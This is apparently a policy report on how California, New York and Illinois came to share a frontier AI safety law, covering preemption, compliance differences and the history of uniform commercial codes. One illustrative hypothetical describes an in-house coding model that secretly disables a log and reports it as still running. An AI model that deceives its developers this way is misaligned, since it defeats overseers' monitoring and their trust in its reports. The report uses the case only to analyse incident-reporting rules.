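# Coordinating frontier AI safety rules across US states without federal legislation

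## Why frontier AI rules are being written state by state

Without a general federal law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, three states have written their own. California enacted its law in September 2025. New York's governor signed one that December, which the legislature later amended, and Illinois followed in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the Illinois act as the third built on the same core template, with additions of its own. Other states can copy the template, change it or ignore it, and nobody is responsible for keeping the versions consistent.

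### What the laws cover

All three laws apply to frontier models, which are legally defined as a subset of foundation models. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude fit that description. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which would take a computer performing a billion billion operations every second a little over three years. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

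Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. Few companies exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), drew on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above the threshold and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. These are outside estimates, and newer models have appeared since. But only a handful of firms have the hardware, expertise and money to advance the frontier, and the heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding year.

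The laws target catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Providing information that anyone could find elsewhere does not count. The laws also do not cover more familiar complaints about AI, such as biased hiring software or faked political videos, which some states handle in separate statutes.

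A mortgage lender can follow one procedure in Ohio and another in Texas, but a frontier developer trains a model once, at great expense, and then serves it everywhere at a low added cost per customer. This makes differing state rules costly. If one state demands a particular test before release, the developer either runs it on the model that the whole country uses or stops selling in that state. Because developers serve one model nationwide, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, find the case for federal rules strongest in model development, and weaker for the many uses of AI in housing, insurance or schools.

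The cost of complying with several states' rules depends on how the rules differ. If one state requires a report within three days and another within fifteen, the developer can report within three and satisfy both. Complying costs more if each state requires a separate audit, with different auditors and a different definition of a pass. The worst case is a contradiction, such as one state ordering a developer to publish a test result that another orders it to keep secret. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins judged that conflicts between state laws on model development were plausible but had not yet occurred. The three laws enacted since then closely resemble one another.

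### States may regulate until federal law displaces them

States can regulate AI under their police power, the general authority to govern for public health, safety and welfare. The federal government has no such general power. Congress can legislate only under specific powers the Constitution grants it, and the most important one for AI is the power to regulate commerce between the states. Federal law overrides conflicting state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. This is called preemption.

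Preemption is express when Congress writes it into the statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and the Supreme Court relied on that clause to stop a state from enforcing guidelines on how airlines advertised their fares. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, shows how much the scope of preemption depends on a clause's wording. "Related to" preempts a broad range of state laws, while "covering", the word in the federal railroad safety statute, displaces a state rule only where federal rules substantially subsume the same subject.

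Preemption is implied when a court infers it from a federal law's structure and purpose. The simplest case is when no one can obey both the federal and state laws. In a Supreme Court hypothetical, federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state forbids the sale of those with less than 8 percent, so the state rule is preempted. Courts also infer preemption where a state law obstructs what Congress set out to do, or where federal law occupies a whole field, as it does in nuclear safety. In an occupied field, even a state rule that agrees with the federal one is void. There is a presumption that Congress does not mean to displace the states' historic powers over safety, but Adkins and his co-authors document that the Court has invoked it inconsistently.

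Congress also decides how far states may go beyond federal requirements. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. The federal hazardous-waste statute, for instance, lets states impose stricter requirements, including on where a disposal site may go. A federal ceiling stops states from going further. The Supreme Court struck down slaughterhouse rules that California had added to the federal ones, even though plants could have followed both, because the federal meat inspection statute bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own.

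Even that wording leaves states a role, because the Court has read similar clauses in other statutes to allow state requirements that match the federal ones and to let states attach their own remedies to them. A federal AI law with the same phrase might therefore stop states from setting different rules but still let each state enforce matching ones.

Congress cannot simply order states to stop legislating. Its preemption clause must give private parties a right or place a restriction on them. An executive order is weaker still. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026) called it far from certain that President Trump's December 2025 order, which relies on legal challenges to state AI laws, would succeed. The Senate had already struck a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill in July 2025. Hung's *State Autonomy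 in AI Governance* (2026) interprets that vote as a clear rejection that did not remove the pressure to centralize authority.

### What harmonization can mean

People who call for harmonized state rules may want different things. Some want every legislature to enact the same text. Others want agencies and courts in every state to interpret that text the same way and ask for the same evidence. A company's compliance staff will often care most about shared acceptance, where every state accepts the same report or safety test as meeting its own requirement. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. For example, states honour one another's driving licences even though each sets its own driving test.

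Identical state laws can still cause problems for a developer. Suppose that State A and State B pass the same statute, word for word. It requires developers to report any case in which a model deceives the developer to get around monitoring, if the way it does so shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The report is due within 72 hours of the developer reasonably believing that such a case has happened. A developer then finds that a coding model it uses in-house switched off a log and described the log as still running.

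Under guidance from State A's emergency management agency, such an episode counts only if the model was capable, at the time, of one of the listed harms. The developer's tests indicate that it was not, so the developer has nothing to file. State B gave the job to its financial regulator, whose examiners treat any concealed tampering with records as serious. They expect a report and the raw logs, and they start the 72 hours at the first automated alert, well before the engineers finished their inquiry, so the developer's report is already late.

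The California, New York and Illinois laws define reportable incidents in nearly the same words, including incidents involving a deceptive model, but they set different recipients and deadlines for reports. California's developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* directs reports to an office inside the Department of Financial Services, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* directs them to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Developers have fifteen days to report in California and 72 hours in the other two states.

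### Four tests

States have tried many ways of aligning their laws in otherwise unrelated fields. We can compare these attempts by asking how many states adopt the rule, whether its text stays the same as legislatures enact and amend it, whether agencies and courts apply it the same way, and how fast the states can update it together.

A frontier AI safety law in three large states already reaches any developer that sells nationwide, so a fourth adoption adds little coverage. The number of adopting states matters more for a commercial code, which is nearly useless to a company trading in all fifty states if only three adopt it. The risk for a frontier AI developer is that a state outside the group passes an incompatible law.

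Quick updates matter more for AI law than for most commercial law, but they make it harder to keep state laws identical. The 10^26 threshold may eventually cover routine models, or miss small ones trained more efficiently. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change the definitions. The New York and Illinois agencies are also to report on possible updates, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively. If each legislature acts on its own agency's advice when it arrives, the three laws will diverge.

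### The dispute over state-by-state rules

The first argument against leaving AI rules to the states is cost. In November 2025 President Trump demanded a single national standard for AI and complained of "50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Two months earlier, Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute think tank, had made the case in more detail to a House subcommittee. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) said that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending around the country, some with different definitions of "artificial intelligence", and that small companies would struggle with the paperwork. He also quoted the Democratic governors of Colorado, Connecticut and New York, who were worried about a patchwork of state laws.

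The bill count is weak evidence about frontier models because most state AI laws regulate particular uses. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most were narrow, and only Colorado's put extensive requirements on developers. The point about small companies is also much weaker for the frontier laws, which reserve their heaviest duties for firms with over $500 million in revenue, though smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new model and notify the state of incidents.

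Thierer's argument about expertise is harder to answer. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes scientific expertise and classified information, and state officials have little of either. Fu and Phillips-Robins, who think sweeping preemption is unnecessary for now, agree that federal agencies will find it far easier to hire people for this work than states will.

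Thierer also objects that Sacramento and Albany should not dictate policy to the nation. This objection is in tension with the complaint about a patchwork, because if developers everywhere follow the strictest large state, they face only one rule. Who chooses that rule is a serious question about democratic authority, since voters in Texas have no say in California's legislature, but it is separate from compliance cost. Congress has sometimes acted against a single outlier. In 2016 it overrode Vermont's labelling law for genetically modified food less than a month after the law took effect. Fu and Phillips-Robins stress that being an outlier was not enough to prompt this, since Vermont's rule also had substantive faults and about half the states had similar measures pending.

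Defenders of state action reply that nobody yet knows which rules work, and that fifty legislatures can test more approaches than Congress alone. CSIS finds support for this in the legislative record. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and later bills left out that requirement. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the idea, while Illinois kept an annual audit. Over successive drafts, the bills lost their most disputed provisions and became more similar.

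That is good evidence about what legislatures will pass and companies will tolerate, but weaker evidence about what prevents harm. Testing which state's rules work better requires outcomes that can differ between states, and a model that behaves the same in Illinois and Texas doesn't provide them. The disasters at issue are also, hopefully, too rare to show which rules prevent them. States can still learn a good deal about procedure, including whether companies report on time, what auditors find, and how much compliance costs.

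AI developers are divided over federal preemption. Anthropic has argued that preemption in a pending federal bill should be "construed narrowly", with doubts resolved in the states' favour, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. A single federal regulator would also not necessarily be less burdensome than state regulation. Critics have long accused the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which both apply uniform national rules, of slowing innovation more than safety requires.

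Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) write in *The State of State AI Law* that dramatically different state laws could create the patchwork that supporters of a moratorium feared, while similar laws could lay the groundwork for shared standards. Car emissions rules roughly followed the first course. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, and manufacturers argued that the state was a special case that no one else needed to copy. They asked for national standards only once New York, Pennsylvania and others began considering their own rules. In 1967 Congress overrode state emissions rules and let California alone seek a waiver, which left the industry with two standards to meet.

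## How California, New York and Illinois came to share one legal text

The shared text grew out of SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024. In *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models* (2024), the reporter Rachael Myrow described its main requirement as testing by companies building large AI models to make sure the models did not harm people. The technology industry ran major lobbying campaigns against the bill, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

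Newsom then convened an expert panel, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, also wrote SB 53 to carry out the panel's recommendations. A California Legislature analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and describes its approach as very light-touch, using transparency to keep developers accountable. The bill lets large developers decide which dangers to test for and how, but requires them to publish their plans and follow them.

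Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. He described the law as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### New York replaces its own bill

By then, New York's legislature had passed a quite different bill, the RAISE Act. The version passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. It covered companies based on their spending on computing, with a threshold of $100 million, whereas California used revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists further differences. New York's bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It required developers to keep a "safety and security protocol" that was less prescriptive about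 governance than California's framework, and it did not require a transparency report.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to change it. New Yorkers call this a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass a second one revising it. Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and it passed its second chamber on 11 March. Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

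The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one, mostly using California's text. The new article drops the release ban and cuts the maximum fines by 90 percent.

In her memorandum, Hochul explains why she wanted changes, but not why she wanted California's wording. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) found no public explanation for the shift, but suggest that California's approach looked less vulnerable to industry blowback. This is a guess, though the provisions New York dropped are the ones companies had most reason to dislike. If it is right, New York joined California partly by requiring less of developers.

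New York copied California's text closely enough to leave an error in a cross-reference. California requires developers to send the state summaries of risks from in-house use of their models, and it puts that duty in the same section as the framework. New York moved the duty to its reporting section, 1422, but its clause exempting the summaries from public-records requests still cites section 1421, where the duty would have been under California's layout. A court would probably disregard the error.

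### Illinois draws on both laws

Illinois adopted the text through a floor amendment to SB 315, a bill pending since January 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* records that the Senate amendment replaced the bill's entire contents before the Senate passed it on 21 May 2026. Governing reported that the bill passed 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, and that AI companies backed it. Before signing it on 6 July, Governor JB Pritzker argued that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". The Daily Herald presented his remarks as part of a state-driven push for a national framework.

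The Illinois drafters took the core from California and several additions from New York. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly has California's whistleblower rules, which New York had left out. It also has New York's registration scheme, 72-hour deadline for incident reports and scale of fines, none of which California has. Both the Illinois and New York registration sections penalize anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without registering, but neither law defines that term. Illinois also added an annual third-party audit.

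### Comparing the three statutes

The table sets out the enacted provisions, with California's taken from the copy of SB 53 in AGORA, a collection of AI laws.

| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
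| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| Frontier AI framework | Ten topics, with a yearly review | Same topics, described "in detail" | Same as California |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
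| Summaries of risk from in-house use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Fees | None | A share of the state's costs | A share of the state's costs |
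| Third-party audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

All three laws rely mainly on a frontier AI framework that each large developer must write. Among other topics, the framework must cover how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models in-house. The developer must then follow its framework and can be fined if it does not.

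One weakness of this design is that a company can more easily avoid violations by promising little in its framework. The laws partly offset this by making the framework public, requiring the developer to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, and prohibiting it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" may also give its attorney general a better argument against a vague framework. A company that wants one document for all three states should therefore write it to meet New York's requirement.

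Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the technical document many developers already publish with a new model, can serve as the report. Since developers meet these duties by publishing, one web page can satisfy all three states. Illinois asks for the summaries in machine-readable form, which should take little extra work.

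The three laws also share a gap, because their civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model and then publishes no transparency report breaks the law but doesn't face a civil penalty under it.

### Differences that change what a developer must do

Large developers face a new registration requirement from January 2027. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement names three contacts and the company's owners. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, while a publicly traded one must list only those with 50 percent or more. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day. New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year, so an annual update sent to both would cover the routine filings.

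The fees are harder to merge. New York and Illinois each divide the cost of administering their law among the large developers it covers, while California charges no fee. Because only a handful of companies are covered, each could pay a noticeable part of two agencies' budgets for reviewing much the same material.

Developers send all three states summaries of their in-house risk assessments, by default every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state. New York's office has to agree to a different schedule, and the Illinois text also refers to the agency's agreement. If one agency refuses a schedule that the others accept, the developer will have to prepare its summaries on the stricter timetable.

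Whistleblower protection differs less among the three states than some accounts suggest. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 both require an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois channel as an advance on California's law. California's law is stronger in court. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, and a successful employee can recover legal fees. SB 315 has no such provisions of its own, but Illinois's general Whistleblower Act applies alongside it. New York's law omits whistleblower protections. Phillips-Robins and Singer think existing state protections probably explain the omission, so it may matter little in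 practice.

New York also limits its act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". The act would almost certainly cover a model that the public can use from New York, but it might not cover one that a company keeps in-house, with its staff and servers elsewhere. The company could still have to send California a risk summary about that model. California's law has no such limit, and Illinois's uses the phrase only in its registration section. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that New York's limit could help the act survive a constitutional challenge.

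The differing incident deadlines and Illinois's audit also change a developer's duties, the audit most of all. The larger fines in New York and Illinois do not change those duties, and even a $3 million fine is only 0.6 percent of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. Many covered companies earn far more than the threshold.

Developers may be able to comply with the two newer laws at little extra cost. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises them that programmes built for California and New York should fit Illinois with "only modest adjustments", and that significant new spending can wait until the audit begins in 2028. Law firms earn money from complicated compliance, which makes this advice somewhat more credible. It is still a forecast, because the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027.

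### How a federal standard could replace state duties

Each of the three laws has a federal-equivalence clause, which lets a developer meet state duties by following a federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes the procedure they share. A state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirements. A developer that wants to follow that standard files a declaration with the agency. The state then treats compliance with the federal standard as compliance with its own rule, and a breach of that standard as a violation of state law.

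In California and New York, the clause covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents. Phillips-Robins and Singer say New York's clause also covers the state's transparency standard, but the enacted text is narrower. A developer using it would still have to meet New York's requirements for a framework, transparency reports, in-house risk summaries and registration. New York also requires a copy of each incident report when the developer sends it to the federal government, so state officials lose no information. California's clause does not require this.

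Illinois's clause covers the whole act, but its standard is harder to meet. The federal document must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act and must require independent audits at least as demanding as the state's. If a federal agency adopted a good incident-reporting rule and nothing else, California and New York could accept it, but Illinois could not.

Each state's agency designates federal standards separately. The agencies in California and New York "may" do so by regulation. Illinois's agency "shall" do so by posting the standard on its website, though it has nothing to post until a federal document meets the conditions. No clause requires one state to follow another's decision, so California could designate a federal standard that New York does not.

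The clauses cover federal guidance documents as well as binding rules. A federal agency with no authority over AI developers could therefore publish a voluntary reporting standard, and the states could then give it legal force. Latham & Watkins points to an executive order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary federal review of new frontier models. If the administration added requirements for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, the result might meet even Illinois's conditions. Morrison Foerster adds that the clauses weaken the argument for implied preemption, since they give state officials a way to remove conflicts with federal law.

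None of the three laws recognises compliance with another state's law, so a developer that has filed everything California requires gets no credit for it in New York or Illinois. This omission is surprising because the statutes share so many sentences. A short amendment adding the words "or state" to each clause could fix it, though the agencies would still have to decide which state laws were equivalent.

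A separate Illinois bill, *SB3444*, proposed a broader kind of recognition, under which a developer could have met its safety duties by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's requirements. It would also have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. The bill went back to a committee in May 2026, the day after the Senate passed SB 315.

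### Whether the shared text is a national standard

Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", because developers will offer their models in those states and everywhere else. Illinois legislators used similar language when the bill passed, according to the Capitol News Illinois report *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill* (2026).

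The claim holds up well for published documents. A company cannot practically show its framework to Californians alone. Texans can read it too, and the company must follow it for the model that Texans use. California's law would have had most of this effect by itself.

The claim is weaker for enforcement. Only the three states' attorneys general can seek the civil penalties, and developers have to send incident reports and in-house risk summaries only to those states. These filings are exempt from public-records laws. If a company departs from its framework, officials in another state, such as Texas, can't sue under these laws and may never see the filing that would have revealed the problem.

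Calling the shared text a "standard" also implies more agreement about safety than the laws contain. They standardise what developers must disclose but leave the substance to each developer. Two developers can set different thresholds for dangerous biological knowledge, run different tests, and both comply. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory disclosure is a sensible first step because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. But someone still has to judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, and Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither California's law nor New York's gives officials a method for analysing the reports they receive.

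So far, then, there is a common disclosure rule with national effects, and only California has begun to apply it.

### Copying aligns laws only when they pass

Copying was a fast way to coordinate. Pritzker signed just over nine months after Newsom, without an interstate body or federal deadline. But some of the conditions were unusual. The text had already been through a veto and a round of industry lobbying in California, where many of the companies are based. New York's governor could refuse to sign until legislators accepted it. Legislators also had few companies to satisfy, and by 2026 those companies preferred a text they already knew.

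Nothing comparable keeps the laws aligned afterwards. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider international standards and federal law when it reviews the definitions each year, and to adopt a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes, but it doesn't mention other states' definitions. New York's office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, so New York could move away from the common text without a vote in its legislature. The California and Illinois laws don't give their agencies this power.

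The additions have also tended to accumulate. New York added registration and fees, and Illinois kept both and added audits. California has since passed a separate law on independent verification organizations, and New York legislators have proposed RAISE Act 2.0, a sequel to their own act. Each change may be an improvement, but a developer has to follow all of them, and the states have no procedure for deciding together which to adopt.

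Michigan's bill predates the template and differs from it. Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. It regulates "large developers" and "critical risks", and BillTrack50 gives its thresholds as $5 million of computing for a single model and $100 million in total over twelve months. A company could meet those thresholds without reaching $500 million in revenue. The bill would also require outside auditors. It drew support from both parties but was facing gridlock by July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025). The last action listed in LegiList's *HB 4668* is the bill's referral to another House committee in March 2026.

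CSIS cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, along with the three enacted laws, as evidence of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks. Phillips-Robins and Singer similarly cite the Michigan bill and one in Utah. They are right about the general ideas, but Michigan's bill would depart from the shared definitions, which decide who must comply.

Massachusetts legislators copied from California from the start. Senator Barry Finegold's first bill, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety*, would have required a kill switch for the riskiest models, much as California's SB 1047 would have. On 8 October 2025, nine days after Newsom signed SB 53, a legislative committee filed a replacement, *Senate No. 2630*, which copied the California law's title and definitions word for word.

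The Massachusetts Senate then went further, attaching AI rules to an economic development bill that it passed on 24 July 2026 (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The rules would have outside evaluators assess each leading developer's models for catastrophic risk at least every 120 days and would make the findings public, though the state could not use the findings to halt development. The evaluators would judge for themselves how dangerous the models are, whereas Illinois's auditors check whether a company has followed its own framework.

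The Massachusetts proposal split the companies that had accepted the earlier laws. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reported that Anthropic called it the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI wanted states to adopt a uniform standard in line with Illinois's law, and warned that frequent reviews would delay the release of models useful for cyber defence. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, argued that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google sided with OpenAI.

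OpenAI's complaint about inconsistency is only partly convincing. A developer could comply with the Massachusetts rules and the other three laws at once, though it would have to pay for more testing and might release some models later. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the evaluations would find and has little to do with whether state laws are uniform. The Massachusetts proposal does weaken the idea that the three states had settled the matter, because a fourth state could change what developers do nationwide even if no other state copied it.

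The bill may still fail. The House version has no AI provisions, and negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed on a text by 3 December 2026, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). If they do not finish before the session ends on 5 January 2027, the bill dies and its supporters will have to start again.

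## How uniform commercial laws spread, and why some failed

The Uniform Law Commission, founded in 1892 and known for most of its history as the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, drafts statutes and urges every state legislature to enact them word for word, though none has to. The fifty states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands appoint its members, more than 300 lawyers, judges and law professors who serve without pay. The Commission's greatest success and some of its clearest failures have been in commercial law.

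### From proposal to statute

A project begins with a study committee, which considers whether states need a uniform law on a subject and whether enough people would support one. If the committee recommends going ahead, the Commission can appoint a drafting committee with a chair, several commissioners and a reporter, usually a law professor who knows the field. The American Bar Association sends an advisor, and interested groups can send observers, who may join the discussion.

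The Uniform Law Commission's drafting committees typically meet three times a year for at least two years, according to its *Drafting Committees*. One of the three meetings takes place at the Commission's annual meeting, where the draft is read line by line before the full Commission. Every act must go through at least two annual meetings before the 53 delegations vote on it, with one vote each. An act needs 20 votes or a majority of the delegations present, whichever is greater, according to LegiSource's *The Uniform Law Process Takes its Time* (2015).

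That vote changes nobody's law. Each legislature then takes up the act on its own calendar, and can amend it or ignore it.

A uniform act takes at least two years to draft, and contested subjects take much longer. The Commission worked on partnership law from 1902 to 1914 because its members disagreed about whether a partnership is a legal entity separate from the partners. The 1914 act treated it as a collection of partners, but the 1997 revision made it a separate entity. The Uniform Probate Code, on wills and estates, took seven years to draft. Both histories come from Stein's *Strengthening Federalism* (2015). Stein admires the Commission and credits it with keeping whole areas of law under state control.

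### The Uniform Commercial Code

The Uniform Commercial Code covers sales of goods, cheques, secured loans and other everyday trade. It began partly as a defence against federal legislation. In 1938 the Supreme Court stopped federal judges from developing a commercial common law, and New York merchants began to press for a federal sales statute. Karl Llewellyn, the law professor who became the Code's chief drafter, at first agreed. William Schnader, the Commission's president, persuaded his colleagues to reject the federal bill and proposed combining the older uniform acts in one code, so that a legislature could make all the changes with a single vote.

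The older acts had spread slowly. The Uniform Sales Act reached 34 states between 1906 and 1947, according to Smythe's *Why Was the Uniform Sales Act Adopted in Some States*. The Commission worked on the Code with the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and academics that judges greatly respected. Both approved the Code in 1951, and Pennsylvania, Schnader's home state, enacted it in 1953.

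Then adoption stalled. Stein reports that many states were waiting for New York, the country's leading commercial state, which had asked its Law Revision Commission to examine the Code. The commission published two volumes of hearings in 1954, three volumes of study in 1955 and a final report in 1956, all listed under Burstein (1954), in *State of New York Report of the Law Revision Commission*. It concluded that New York should not enact the Code without a thorough revision. The sponsors revised their text, Massachusetts enacted the Code in 1957, and New York followed in 1962. By 1968 it was law in 49 states. Louisiana, which has its own civil code, adopted several articles in 1974.

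In the 1950s, New York's objections went to sponsors who could revise the official text for every state. New York's governor also held out for changes to the RAISE Act, but the frontier AI laws have no shared official text. When New York or Illinois improves its law, the improvement stays in that state unless another legislature copies it.

States can also change a uniform law together quickly if delay would hurt them. Article 9 of the Code deals with loans secured on personal property, such as a company's equipment. A lender protects its claim by filing a notice with a state office, and a revision approved in 1998 changed which state the lender should file in. If states had switched at different times, their laws could have required a lender to file in different states for the same loan. The drafters therefore wrote a common effective date of 1 July 2001 into the text. Nearly every state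 met it, and the last few followed within six months.

Lenders wanted the Article 9 revision, and a state that missed the date would have made borrowing harder for its own businesses. A state that never passes a frontier AI law faces no similar disadvantage, because its residents already use models that developers run under California's rules.

Most revisions lack that urgency. The sponsors issued a new Article 1, containing the Code's general definitions, in December 2001. The New York City Bar Association's *Second Report on Revised Article 1 of the Uniform Commercial Code* counted 37 states that had enacted it while New York was still considering it. New York did not enact it until 2014. The text also changed as states adopted it. The New Jersey Law Revision Commission's *Final Report and Recommendations Relating to Uniform Commercial Code Article 1 (2001)* (2005) advised adopting the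 article with an exception. Almost every legislature refused the article's new rule on which state's law the parties to a contract may choose, and the sponsors eventually replaced it.

### The software act that states passed laws to block

By the 1990s the Code fitted the software business badly, because Article 2 covers sales of goods and software companies usually license their products. The sponsors therefore began drafting an Article 2B. Its most disputed provisions made "shrinkwrap" licences enforceable. Customers can read the terms of these licences only after buying the product and opening the box. Under the draft, customers who went on to use the software had generally accepted the terms, but those who objected could return it for a refund.

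*Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales* (Kobayashi and Ribstein, 1999) lists librarians, the Federal Trade Commission, newspaper publishers and the Motion Picture Association of America among the opponents. In April 1999 the two sponsors announced that the rules would not become part of the Uniform Commercial Code. The Uniform Law Commission continued alone and in July approved them as a separate statute, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act.

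Kobayashi and Ribstein predicted that the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act would do poorly. Legislatures had adopted revisions of the Uniform Commercial Code almost as a formality, but this act no longer carried the Code's name or had the American Law Institute's support. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted it. Iowa, North Carolina, West Virginia and Vermont passed laws to protect their residents from it, because a software company anywhere could choose Virginia law to govern its licences. The Uniform Law Commission stopped promoting the act in 2003.

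The Commission approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act at the same 1999 meeting, and nearly every state adopted it. It made electronic signatures and records valid, which few people opposed. Because it succeeded, the other act's failure can't be due entirely to the Commission or to the subject of computing.

The sponsors were meanwhile trying to modernise Article 2 itself. A March 1999 draft would have let courts refuse to enforce standard terms in consumer contracts if those terms departed from reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. Business groups objected to the revision, and in 2003 the sponsors settled for more modest amendments. The textbook chapter *Commercial Transactions* notes that no state had adopted them, and the sponsors withdrew them in 2011. The compromise had probably removed most of the reasons to lobby for the amendments. Sellers and buyers already had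 a text that courts had spent decades interpreting, and small improvements were not worth the trouble of changing it.

### Privacy laws spread by copying

The Commission's privacy act came too late. Virginia enacted its Consumer Data Protection Act in March 2021, and the Commission approved the Uniform Personal Data Protection Act that July. Legislators who wanted a privacy bill could then choose between Virginia's law, which companies were already preparing to follow, and an untried draft.

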